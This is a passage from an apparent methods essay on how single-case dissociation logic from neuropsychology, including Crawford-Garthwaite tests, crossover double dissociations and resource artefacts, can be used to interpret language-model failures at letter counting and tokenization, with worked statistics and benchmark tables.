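A model can also answer a famous question correctly without having the ability that the question is supposed to test. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues took screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on variants of the strawberry question. Gemini failed when they misspelled the word with an extra r and added a parenthesis. In January 2026 they took more screenshots, which they present as evidence that recent models were explicitly trained on the original question.

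This is plausible, but screenshots of answers can't establish what was in the training data. People had discussed the question online for two years, so models could have picked up the answer without any developer intending it. Either way, a correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count. The failures are also weak evidence of how common such errors are, because Rabe and colleagues chose them from a few attempts to trip the models up.

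Misspelled versions of a famous word also test whether the model can ignore what it has memorized about the original, so a model that can count letters may still fail by relying on memory. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints a model's reasoning about "strawberrry", with three r's after the e. The model listed the letters and correctly counted four r's. It then considered whether the user had meant "strawberry", which it wrongly recalled as having two, before returning to four.

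A better test uses many unfamiliar words that match "strawberry" in length, number of tokens and number of r's. If the model does much better on "strawberry" than on the others, it has probably learned the answer for that word.

There is equal reason to be suspicious of the model's success on the task it does well. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, found that models answering questions about everyday situations were sometimes right for the wrong reason. Models may also have memorised the answers. Hu and Frank used two datasets that were public before any of their models finished training. They argued that memorisation mattered little because they were comparing two ways of asking the same questions, and it should help both about equally. A researcher comparing two different tasks can't rely on this argument, since the model may have seen the answers to only one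 of them.

### Step-by-step reasoning and tools

A model may be doing a different task depending on whether it answers at once, reasons in writing or runs code. Once it has written s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, it can use the letters in its own text instead of recovering them from the word's tokens. If it runs a line of Python, the program does the counting. The errors that Ait Hou and colleagues found in list counting almost disappeared when three of the models enumerated the items first.

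Writing the letters out doesn't guarantee success, though. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a response in which the model spelled "strawberry" correctly, spent a long time deciding whether it had eight, nine or ten letters, and then said it had two r's without counting them.

Researchers should apply the same rules for written reasoning and tool use to both tasks, and should report results with and without reasoning separately. If a gap disappears when the model reasons in writing, the gap reflects its ability to answer in one step. If the model can use tools on only one task, the comparison can't show that the failure is selective.

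### One difference instead of two verdicts

Once the tasks are fair, we still have to decide whether the gap between the scores is large enough to matter. Neuropsychologists used to test for a dissociation by checking whether a patient was "impaired" on one task and "normal" on the other. But the cutoff between impaired and normal is arbitrary, and two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of it.

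In *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2005) simulated patients who were equally impaired on two tasks. The old criteria very often found a dissociation in these patients. Crawford and Garthwaite's own criteria also require the difference between a patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the same difference in healthy people, which reduced the errors to an acceptable level.

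*On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* describes two people with lifelong face blindness who scored in the normal range on several tests with objects. Under the old criteria, this was a dissociation between faces and objects. The researchers still tested whether the difference between face and object scores was unusual, and concluded that the condition showed no such dissociation.

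Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the formulas. When both tasks use the same scale, the test is

$$t_{n-1}=\frac{(x^*-\bar x)-(y^*-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\left(s_x^2+s_y^2-2r s_x s_y\right)\frac{n+1}{n}}}.$$

Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the two scores of the case under study. The $n$ controls have means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and a correlation $r$ between the tasks. The factor $\frac{n+1}{n}$ and the $t$ distribution allow for the rough estimates that a small control group gives. For tasks on different scales, a more complicated version first converts the scores to standard deviation units.

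Suppose we compare a model with ten others on letter counting and word counting, and scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6. To test each task separately, we subtract the ten models' mean score from the model's score and divide by $s\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$, which is 8.39 here. If the result is below −1.83, the model counts as impaired on that task at the usual 5% level.

| | Letter counting | Word counting |
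|---|---|---|
| Ten comparison models, mean (standard deviation) | 70% (8) | 74% (8) |
| Model under study | 54% | 62% |
| $t$ | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| Verdict | impaired | normal |

Under the old criteria this is a dissociation. But the model is 16 points below average on one task and 12 below on the other, so the difference to test is only 4 points:

$$t_9=\frac{-16-(-12)}{\sqrt{(64+64-76.8)\times 1.1}}=\frac{-4}{7.50}=-0.53.$$

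About 61% of comparable models would show a difference at least this large in either direction. So there is no evidence that the failure is selective, only that the model is fairly weak at both tasks. If it had scored 80% on word counting, the difference would have been 22 points and $t$ would have been −2.93, a result expected in less than 2% of comparable models.

With ten comparison models, the difference must reach about 17 points to be statistically significant. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is equally impaired on both tasks. Rittmo and McIntosh stress that low power is a general problem with single cases. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes to reduce this problem by requiring only that the difference between tasks be unusual, without separately establishing that the case is impaired. This suits language models well, because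 nobody has a good definition of a normal one.

The version of the test for different scales also becomes unreliable when a case is far from the controls on both tasks. Its false-positive rate starts to rise beyond two standard deviations and reaches nearly 35% at eight. Comparing a very small model with a group of large ones could easily produce scores that extreme.

### What replaces the control group

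The difficult part of the example is finding the ten comparison models. Researchers have four kinds of substitute for a group of healthy people, and use them to answer different questions.

Testing more words shows whether the gap would hold for other words of the same kind. In the example, the difference between 54 and 62 correct out of 100 could easily be chance, while the difference between 540 and 620 out of 1,000 could not. But even a reliable gap may only mean that one task is harder for all models. The comparison models also scored 4 points lower on letter counting, which accounts for half of the 8-point gap.

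*Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* has no control data for some simple tasks, such as naming the month after a given one, because healthy people were expected to score nearly 100%. For these tasks, it relies on the items and compares each patient's two scores directly. Near-perfect control scores would have been little help anyway, because they vary so little that a small drop looks extreme. If nine comparison models score 100% and one scores 98%, a model with 96% is six standard deviations below the mean.

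*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many cases where rewording a question or reordering its parts changes the answer. It distinguishes failing a task outright from seeming to perform adequately but breaking down under small changes. You can't distinguish these with a single prompt, so both tasks need several wordings, and the gap in performance between them should appear in most of those wordings.

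A developer can train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the seed that sets the random starting values. These copies are the closest thing to a control group because they show how much the gap varies when the design stays the same. Training several copies is expensive, so this is practical mainly for small models.

Sibling models, meaning other sizes and versions from the same family, are much easier to get, but they may behave differently, as the two Gemma models do in list counting. They also share data and design, so they aren't independent the way unrelated people are. Acharya and colleagues had 16 models from only seven families. They checked whether their trends held within families, and they resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty, which is more accurate than treating the models as independent.

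The comparison also needs to account for model size. A researcher could adjust for parameter count much as neuropsychologists adjust for age, which *Globally famous, locally recognized* does when comparing people's scores on different face tests. With only a handful of sibling models, though, the adjustment would be very imprecise, and the $p$-value is better read as a rough description of how unusual the gap is.

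## Looking for the opposite failure, and what it rules out

Suppose a model passes all these checks and is still much worse at counting letters than its skill with words would suggest. This one-way dissociation could mean that the model has a faulty part for letters. It could also be a resource artefact, meaning that one system handles both letters and words, but letters place more demand on it.

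### One system with two curves

Davies defines a resource as something that damage reduces and that never improves performance when there is less of it. It might be the number of working neurons in a region of a patient's brain, or the share of a language model's attention heads left after an ablation or, more loosely, the model's size. A performance–resource curve plots the score on a task against the amount of resource. It can have any shape as long as it never falls when the resource increases.

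When two tasks share a resource, scores on the easier task may stay near 100% until most of the resource is gone, while scores on the harder one drop from the start. A subject with a little less of the resource than usual then looks normal on the easier task and impaired on the harder one.

Crawford and Garthwaite's tests don't rule out this possibility, because a model with less of the resource may have an unusually large gap between its scores for this reason. Choosing two tasks on which strong models score equally well doesn't rule it out either, because scores that match when the resource is plentiful can still differ when there is less of it.

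### Stating a rule and applying it

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) uses a dissociation of this kind to argue that language models have separate pathways for explaining procedures and for carrying them out. Zhang reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although both could explain correctly how to compare decimals, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome".

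In all of these examples, models explain a procedure well but execute it poorly, which could be because executing it is harder. One explanation of how to compare decimals covers every pair of numbers, and textbooks repeat it in similar words, while each new comparison or multiplication needs its own answer. The opposite failure would be a model that multiplies reliably but can't explain how to multiply.

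Claude's explanation of the procedure also counts against a simple split, because it used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and compared them correctly. Claude could therefore make the comparison in at least one context, perhaps because it wrote out the steps. Zhang also found that LLaMA2-7B-chat completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number". The association with September 11 may therefore make this pair unusually hard to compare.

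Zhang also has evidence from the activations of LLaMA2-7B-chat on 250 arithmetic problems, each written in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), an equation ("56 × 76 = 4256") and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4,256 in total. The activations for the instructions formed their own cluster, while those for the equations and the worker sentences were closer to each other.

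This goes beyond a behavioural gap, but it doesn't establish separate pathways. The instructions differ from the other two forms in vocabulary and style, and a model would probably represent such different texts differently however it multiplied. The equation and the worker sentence also both contain the answer. A researcher could control for this by comparing instructions and results in a subject that involves no calculation, such as recipes and descriptions of finished dishes. If these separate just as clearly, the clusters reflect the type of text. Whatever the result, a researcher would still have to disrupt explanation while leaving calculation intact, and then do the reverse, to support Zhang's conclusion. Without that, the evidence is a one-way dissociation and a difference in how the model represents three kinds of sentence.

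### Two definitions of a double dissociation

Finding the opposite failure in another subject seems to solve the problem, but this depends on which scores the researcher compares. Davies distinguishes two patterns:

- *DD1.* Patient A does significantly better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does significantly better on Task II than on Task I.
- *DD2.* Patient A does significantly better than patient B on Task I, and patient B does significantly better than patient A on Task II.

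DD1 compares each patient's two scores with each other, while DD2, which this field calls a crossover, compares the patients with each other on each task. The two are easy to confuse, but only DD2 rules out a resource artefact.

Suppose one system does both tasks. Performance on Task I withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II falls linearly as damage increases.

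| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (undamaged) | 100 | 100 |
| 60% (patient A) | 95 | 60 |
| 30% (patient B) | 20 | 30 |

Patient A scores 35 points higher on Task I than on Task II, and patient B scores 10 points higher on Task II than on Task I. If both differences are reliable, this is DD1. Yet A scores higher than B on both tasks, and the only difference between them is that B has more damage.

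Now suppose that B had scored 70 on Task II instead of 30. No single resource could produce these scores. Call the patients' resources $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the two curves $f_1$ and $f_2$. Since neither curve ever falls,

$$f_1(r_A) > f_1(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B, \qquad f_2(r_B) > f_2(r_A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_B > r_A.$$

The two conclusions can't both be true. The argument works for curves of any shape, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the resource is or how to measure it.

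Resource artefacts of the DD1 kind are easy to produce in simulations. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular ones, which had to be learned individually. One set of irregular items appeared 20 times as often in training as one set of regular items. As Bullinaria damaged the network, the performance curves for these two sets crossed, so which set survived better could depend on the amount of damage. Researchers risk the same artefact when they compare a small model with a large one, or a light ablation with a heavy one.

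DD2 is still necessary when scores are classified as normal or impaired, because two patients with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. HM and KF, the two memory patients, show a much clearer crossover, since HM was far better than KF at repeating digits and far worse at learning word pairs.

DD2 still assumes that more of the resource never hurts. Model size doesn't always meet that assumption, since larger models in Acharya and colleagues' work were more likely to continue a sentence instead of answering the question. Davies describes a trained network in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed only the multiplier on the input to the hidden units (those between input and output). The network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rule when the multiplier was low, and better on exceptions when it was high. A single setting can therefore produce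 opposite failures if different tasks need different values of it.

### Plotting one task against another

State-trace analysis relaxes this assumption. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each patient, model or experimental condition. If both scores depend on a single underlying quantity and rise with it, the points lie on a rising curve. A crossover is a pair of points that no rising curve could pass through.

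But the underlying quantity might help on one task and hurt on the other, as a model's tendency to give short answers could. The points would then lie on a falling curve, and every pair would look like a crossover even though only one thing varied. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988 and returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Their test looks for a reversed association, in which the scores on both tasks rise together between one pair of conditions, while between another pair one score rises and the other falls. Neither a rising curve nor a falling one can pass through all these points, so more than one underlying process must affect the scores. Three conditions can be enough, since the two pairs may share one.

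Dunn and Kirsner also concluded that these processes must be independent of one another. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, found a counterexample. Let performance on a task be the sum of two processes, $t_1 = p_1 + p_2$, and let the second process weaken as the first one grows, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Then

$$t_1 = p_1 - p_1^2,$$

which rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and falls after that. If scores on another task rise steadily with $p_1$, the two tasks first improve together and then diverge. There are two processes here, but setting one also sets the other.

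Something similar could happen if further training strengthened one component of a model at the expense of another. A reversed association across checkpoints would then be real, but it wouldn't show that anyone could disrupt one process and leave the other intact, as separable mechanisms require. Kadlec and van Rooij conclude that one can rule out linked processes only under the strictest assumption they considered, that both processes help on both tasks and rise and fall together. Under that assumption, a simple crossover is enough to reject a single process.

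### Mistral, Llama and four letter tasks

Published benchmark scores contain many crossovers. The table gives the accuracy of seven models on the four tasks in *CharBench*, which involve questions about letters in words and other short strings. *CharBench* didn't use the scores to look for double dissociations, so the comparison below only illustrates the method.

| Model | Count a given letter | Count distinct letters | Find first position | Find last position |
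|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |

Mistral-7B beats Llama-3.3-70B by almost 10 points at counting a given letter and loses by 13 points at finding its first position. This is DD2 without DD1, since both models are better at counting than at finding. GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini on both tasks, so there is also a reversed association. Differences of 10 points are very unlikely to be sampling error in a benchmark of this size. So a single scale of ability can't explain the scores, and neither can size, since Llama has ten times as many parameters as Mistral.

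It doesn't follow that counting and finding have separate mechanisms. If they did, we might expect the two counting tasks to rank the models in much the same order. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, counting a given letter and finding its first position rank 6 in opposite orders. The two counting tasks also rank 6 pairs in opposite orders, compared with only 4 for counting distinct letters and finding the first position, and only 1 for the two finding tasks. Counting a given letter seems to be the unusual task, rather than counting in general.

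One possible reason is a habit of answering "1", which would often be correct because most letters in a short word occur only once. Mistral's accuracy at counting a given letter tended to fall as the number of occurrences rose (a correlation of −0.53), while Llama's showed almost no such relationship (−0.01). Llama's accuracy was more strongly correlated with the length of the word (−0.36). A habit of answering "1" would produce Mistral's pattern, but so would a real attempt to count that tends to miss repeated letters. The crossover would disappear if Mistral lost its lead on questions whose correct answers were evenly split among one, two and three.

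Low scores on the finding tasks may reflect a numbering habit instead of an inability to find letters. Models had to number positions from 0, so a model that located the letter but counted from 1 would get every answer wrong. The models did tend to give positions that were too high when looking for the last occurrence, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Mistral and Llama were also trained on different data. One model may have had more practice with counting questions and the other with questions about positions, so their scores could differ in this way even if their internal structures are similar. The crossover is evidence that at least two things about these models affect their scores, but these could be a default answer and a numbering convention rather than two mechanisms. A crossover between two lesions in copies of one model would be much better evidence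 for two mechanisms, because the copies would have had identical training and answering habits before the lesions.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

Even a perfect crossover can occur without separate systems. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives a simple example, in which one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from a few chemical details, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer from the allergies that people have two. Two tasks can likewise produce a crossover while sharing nearly all their components, as long as each has one small part of its own that can fail.

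Opposite failures can occur even when neither task has parts of its own. Chater imagines a javelin thrower and a shot-putter, each with blisters from practising too much. Each can still do the other's event, because both events use the whole hand but put more pressure on different parts of it. Davies calls the general form of this explanation two complementary resource artefacts. Two modules contribute to both tasks, but one task depends more heavily on the first module and the other on the second.

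Backup strategies can produce the same pattern when both tasks normally use every component to the same degree. Chater's example is writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, both of which people normally do standing up and with their dominant hand. Someone who injures that hand can't write but can pick fruit with the other one. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The backup heads that take over after an ablation in language models are a close equivalent. If two tasks share their main heads and only one task has backups, removing the main heads will impair only the task without backups.

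Double dissociations can occur even in systems with no natural divisions. Shallice pointed out that one patient may be blind 15 degrees from the centre of vision and see normally at 9 degrees, while another has the opposite problem. The patients have damage to different places on a continuous map, and nobody thinks that vision has separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. The list-counting results described earlier call for similar caution. Qwen 2.5 32B did better on even-length lists and Llama 3.1 70B on odd-length ones, which has the form of DD1, but it would be strange to conclude that there are separate mechanisms for even and odd numbers.

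#### Plaut's reading network

The most famous artificial case is in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which addressed a real pair of patients. According to Bullinaria, patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly. This crossover suggests separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

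Plaut's network had no such systems. It learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, and then to its pronunciation. One set of connections, the feedforward pathway, produced a rough version of the meaning, and another, the recurrent "clean-up" pathway, refined it. Both pathways handled every word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the clean-up pathway could do more to correct a poor first version. Removing 20% of the feedforward connections severely impaired abstract words and mostly spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

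Bullinaria thinks that much of the disagreement over this result is about the word "module". The two lesions were in places that did different jobs, so in that sense the double dissociation was correct evidence that the network had two functionally different parts. It would be a mistake to name those parts after the tasks, as an abstract-word system and a concrete-word system, because they do rough and fine processing. A researcher who found separate lesions for counting letters and counting words could make the same mistake.

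This defence of the method has limits. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, note that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could sometimes cause either deficit. They built a simpler network with two layers, trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between the layers produced both kinds of deficit at every level of severity, while damage to the recurrent connections affected only concrete words. So damage at one site was enough to produce a double dissociation, although the network still had some division of labour.

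#### Random damage to a single network

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) went further and used a network with no division of labour. They trained it to form both the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs, then made 1,065 separate lesions, each removing a random 3% of its connections. The effects still varied a lot. Scores for each type of word roughly followed a skewed bell curve, with a few lesions doing very little harm and a few doing a great deal. Some lesions mostly spared irregular nouns and impaired regular verbs, and others did the opposite.

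Juola and Plunkett compare this to an emergency ward, where most head injuries cause an unremarkable mixture of problems. Neurologists write up the unusual patients, who may simply be the extremes of the same distribution. These results don't contradict the proof about crossovers, because the proof assumes a single resource. Each round of damage removed the same number of connections, but a different set of them. A network without modules can still have many parts that matter more for some words than for others.

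Some of these double dissociations may be unreliable. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so gaining or losing one noun changed its relative score by 5 percentage points. Bullinaria also argues that small networks exaggerate the effect. Each output is a sum of contributions from hidden units, and in a small network one contribution can be larger than the total. Removing that unit then changes the answer, so the unit behaves like a tiny module. These large contributions were common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. In larger networks the double dissociations disappeared, and only the expected one-way pattern remained, with irregular items failing first. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the problem takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

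Modern language models have far more units than these networks, but the risk depends on how evenly those units contribute to a task. When a task depends heavily on a single neuron, as in Ahmad and colleagues' true/false task, even a large model can behave like one of Bullinaria's small networks.

### Endless division

The psychologist Guy Van Orden and two colleagues made a more general complaint in 2001, using reading disorders as their main example. They argued that researchers who search for dissociations assume that modules exist, then look for pure cases, meaning patients with only one deficit. Supporters of different theories disagree about what counts as pure, so they keep adding conditions and looking for purer patients. The list of pure cases never stabilizes, and the supposed modules keep dividing into smaller ones.

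This could happen much faster with language models, because testing another model on another task takes so little effort. In the *CharBench* scores, for example, DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama-3.1-405B at finding the first occurrence of a letter, 57.9% to 54.2%, but loses at finding the last, 38.7% to 41.0%. Anyone who inferred a mechanism from every such crossover would have to posit separate mechanisms for finding the first and last occurrences.

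### What a double dissociation is worth

Davies accepts that all these counterexamples are possible. They would refute a strict rule of logic, but not an inference to the best explanation. They do change which explanations are available. When the alternatives were diagrams of boxes and arrows, a diagram with two boxes was the best explanation almost by default. Artificial networks added serious alternatives, so researchers now have to compare them.

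Davies's main example is reading aloud. Some patients can read regular words and invented ones but mispronounce irregular words such as "pint", while others can read real words but not invented ones. Two theories can explain this double dissociation. One assigns irregular and invented words to separate routes. The other also has two routes, but one of them helps with both kinds of word. The dispute has therefore moved to other evidence, such as patients with damaged knowledge of word meanings who can still read irregular words. The second theory can explain these patients only if their routes divided the work differently before the injury, an explanation Coltheart considers unfalsifiable.

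Bayes' theorem gives a more exact version of Davies's argument. Let $T_1$ be a theory with one route, $T_2$ a theory with two, and $DD$ the double dissociation. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(T_2\mid DD)}{\Pr(T_1\mid DD)}=\frac{\Pr(DD\mid T_2)}{\Pr(DD\mid T_1)}\times\frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)}.$$

The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence should shift the odds. A double dissociation favours two routes if it is more likely in a two-route network than in a one-route network, even if a one-route network can also produce one.

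Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow supplied one of the numbers in 2006, using 13,720 random lesions of a single-route network. By their strictest definition, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and only one did the reverse. The probability that two lesions picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore

$$2\times\frac{126}{13{,}720}\times\frac{1}{13{,}720}\approx 1.3\text{ in a million}.$$

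To get a likelihood ratio, someone would have to damage a comparable two-route network in the same way. The imbalance between 126 and 1 is informative because Plunkett and Bandelow expect a single route to make one direction more common, while separate routes don't require this. This is a reason to report how often each failure occurs, not only the best example of each.

The figure of 1.3 in a million applies only if the two cases are a random pair. Judging from the same counts, someone who made 1,000 such lesions and looked for the most striking ones would have about a 7% chance of finding a double dissociation. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single reverse case. Patients in case reports are also selected for striking deficits. With language models, researchers can at least report how many models, tasks and lesions they tried.

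Knowing where the lesions are also helps. Davies illustrates this with invented probabilities for an imaginary brain that has two locations. On the one-route theory, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.001. On the two-route theory, the routes are equally likely to be spread across the whole brain or to have one location each. If they are spread out, the chance is again 0.001. If they are in separate locations, the chance is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and zero when the damage is in the same place.

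If nobody knows where the damage is, the two-route theory gives an average chance of 0.0255 and a likelihood ratio of 25.5. If the lesions are known to be in different places, these rise to 0.0505 and 50.5. This increase depends on the routes having the same locations in both patients. If the locations are as likely to be swapped as not, the ratio falls back to 25.5. Two copies of one language model can't have their components swapped in this way, but two models from different developers might.

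A crossover between two lesions of the same model is therefore fairly strong evidence of separable mechanisms, if the researcher tried few lesions, tested many words and looked for backups. A crossover between two different models is much weaker evidence, and DD1 alone is no better evidence than a one-way dissociation.

Separable mechanisms may still have almost everything in common, as in Chater's example of prawns and peanuts. We can't infer from scores on two tasks how much the mechanisms share, or what the parts that differ do. Chater points out that even a one-way dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it, which is why KF's case mattered so much. A failure in a language model will be most informative when an existing explanation of the model implies that it shouldn't happen.

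## Testing the tokenization account of spelling failures from outside

According to the tokenization account, language models fail at spelling tasks because they receive tokens rather than letters. Researchers can test this account without examining the model's internals by varying the words they ask about, changing how the letters reach the model, or training similar models on different input.

### What the account predicts

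The more plausible version of the account is that a model learns the letters in its tokens incompletely or in a form that is hard to use, so letter tasks are much harder than they would be if the letters arrived separately. The strict version, in which a model can't know these letters, is too strong because a model could learn them in training. Three predictions follow from the weaker version.

1. Errors should depend on the tokens. Long tokens hide more letters than short ones, so they should cause more errors.
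2. Giving the model the letters should repair the failure.
3. Models that read bytes should not show the failure. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and each English letter takes up exactly one, so such a model receives "strawberry" as ten separate items.

The prediction about errors needs some care, because counting a letter and finding it require different information. Suppose a word consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, and a letter first occurs in token $t_k$. If $c(t_i)$ is the number of times the letter occurs in token $t_i$, $|t_i|$ is that token's length, and positions start from 0, then

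$$\text{count}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(t_i),\qquad \text{position}=\sum_{i<k}|t_i|+o_k,$$

where $o_k$ is the letter's place within its own token. With the split "str", "aw", "berry", the first b is at position 3 + 2 + 0 = 5.

To count how often a letter appears in a word, a model needs one small number per token, usually 0 or 1. To find a letter's position, it needs the length of every earlier token and the letter's place within its own token. The letter could be in any of eight places in an eight-letter token, but only one in a one-letter token. Token length should therefore matter more for finding letters than for counting them. The tokenization account doesn't clearly predict any effect of the number of tokens, because splitting a word into more tokens gives the model more numbers to add but also makes each token shorter.

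### Where the errors fall

Omri Uzan and Yuval Pinter built *CharBench*, whose accuracy scores appear in the previous section, to study how tokenization relates to errors. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, balanced by length, from a large text collection. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 had to answer with only a number, which kept them from spelling the word out first. The models averaged 77% accuracy when counting a given letter, 48% when counting distinct letters, 44% when finding a letter's first position, and 32% when finding its last position.

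Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. The table gives averages over the seven models. A negative number means accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Task | Correct answer | Word length | Number of tokens | Characters per token | Length of the token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.14 | – |
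| Count distinct letters | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.22 | – |
| Find first position | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Find last position | +0.07 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

When the models counted a given letter, the true count affected their accuracy considerably, but the number of tokens hardly did. When they looked for a letter's first position, the length of the token containing it also affected accuracy. In GPT-4o, the most accurate model, token length was the best predictor of errors in finding both first positions (−0.25) and last positions (−0.26). These results roughly match the two formulas, so the tokenization account can be right about finding letters while explaining little about counting them.

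For first positions in GPT-4o, token length seems to have some effect on accuracy beyond that of word length. Long tokens tend to occur in long words, which were harder anyway, but if word length were the only cause, token length couldn't correlate with accuracy more strongly than word length does. The correlations were −0.25 for token length and −0.14 for word length. The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in correctness.

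Guessing by weaker models may hide any effect of tokens. GPT-3.5's accuracy at finding a letter's last position in a word was almost unrelated to token length (a correlation of −0.01), but it was much more often right when the letter was near the end of the word (a correlation of 0.47 with relative position). A model that always guessed a late position would show this pattern whatever the tokens were. Similarly, three models counted distinct letters much better when few letters repeated, as we would expect if they often just gave the length of the word.

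Uzan and Pinter found negligible overlap between models' counting errors in *CharBench*, which also counts against tokenization as the main cause of those errors. The two Llama models use the same tokenizer, so they should tend to miscount the same words if how words are split into tokens determined which ones they miscounted. Errors in finding a character's last position overlapped much more, although GPT-4o was again an exception.

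A more direct test would compare the same word under two different splits, which none of this does. A leading space can change how a word is split into tokens, so a researcher could ask about each word with and without the space.

### Models that can spell a word but not edit it

If models don't know the letters in their tokens, they shouldn't be able to spell. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested this by giving letter tasks to models with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters. Most letter tasks had a matching word task. For example, a model might have to add a letter after every "e" in a word, and add a word after every "the" in a sentence. A model that can do the word task has understood the instruction.

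The models were good at writing a word with spaces between its letters and at putting a spaced-out word back together, but much worse at editing letters. The 104-billion-parameter Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Since the models could spell, missing knowledge of the letters does not fully explain their editing failures. Edman and colleagues suspect that spelling was easier because it resembles text in the models' training data. They also saw no clear effect of vocabulary size, although the models' vocabularies ranged from about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

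Training can also nearly eliminate a counting failure without changing the tokens. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words and tested it on 7,790 others. Its error rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. They then tested it on letters it had not been trained to count, and did the same with versions trained on "a" and "m".

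| Model | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained on r | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained on a | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Trained on m | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

The strict form of the account is hard to reconcile with the first column. The improvement on untrained letters is more interesting, because examples about r contain no information about how many m's a token has. GPT-4o probably had this information already, and training on r made it easier to use. If so, the original failure was closer to not using an existing mechanism than to lacking input.

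A change in default answers could also explain part of the transfer. Most English words contain no "m", so a model that had learned to answer "0" more readily would improve on "m" without getting better at counting. It would improve less on a common letter such as "a", which is where the transfer failed. Testing the trained models on equal numbers of words in which the letter appears zero, one and two times would show how much of the improvement comes from better counting.

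### Giving the model the letters

Rabe and colleagues supplied the letters through the embeddings. In their "spelling bee" method, the embedding of token $t$ is

$$e(t)=\frac12\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t)+\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathrm{RoPE}(e_{b_i},i)\right).$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the ordinary embedding, $e_{b_i}$ is a learned embedding for the token's $i$-th byte, and $\alpha$ keeps the two parts about the same size. RoPE rotates each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. Without it, the byte embeddings for "rat" and "tar" would have the same sum.

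They trained two models with just over 900 million parameters on the same data in the same order, one with these embeddings and one without. The embeddings improved counting by 14.8 points and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position by 5.9 points, to 16.2%, but reversal stayed at 0%.

Both improvements fit the tokenization account, but a model that had received every letter still got almost three-quarters of the counts wrong. The method combines as many as 16 letters by adding them into one list of numbers, which the model must then take apart. Both models were small and had no special training in counting. If the letter being counted usually occurred once, a model that always answered "1" would have beaten them both, so some of the improvement may come from better guesses.

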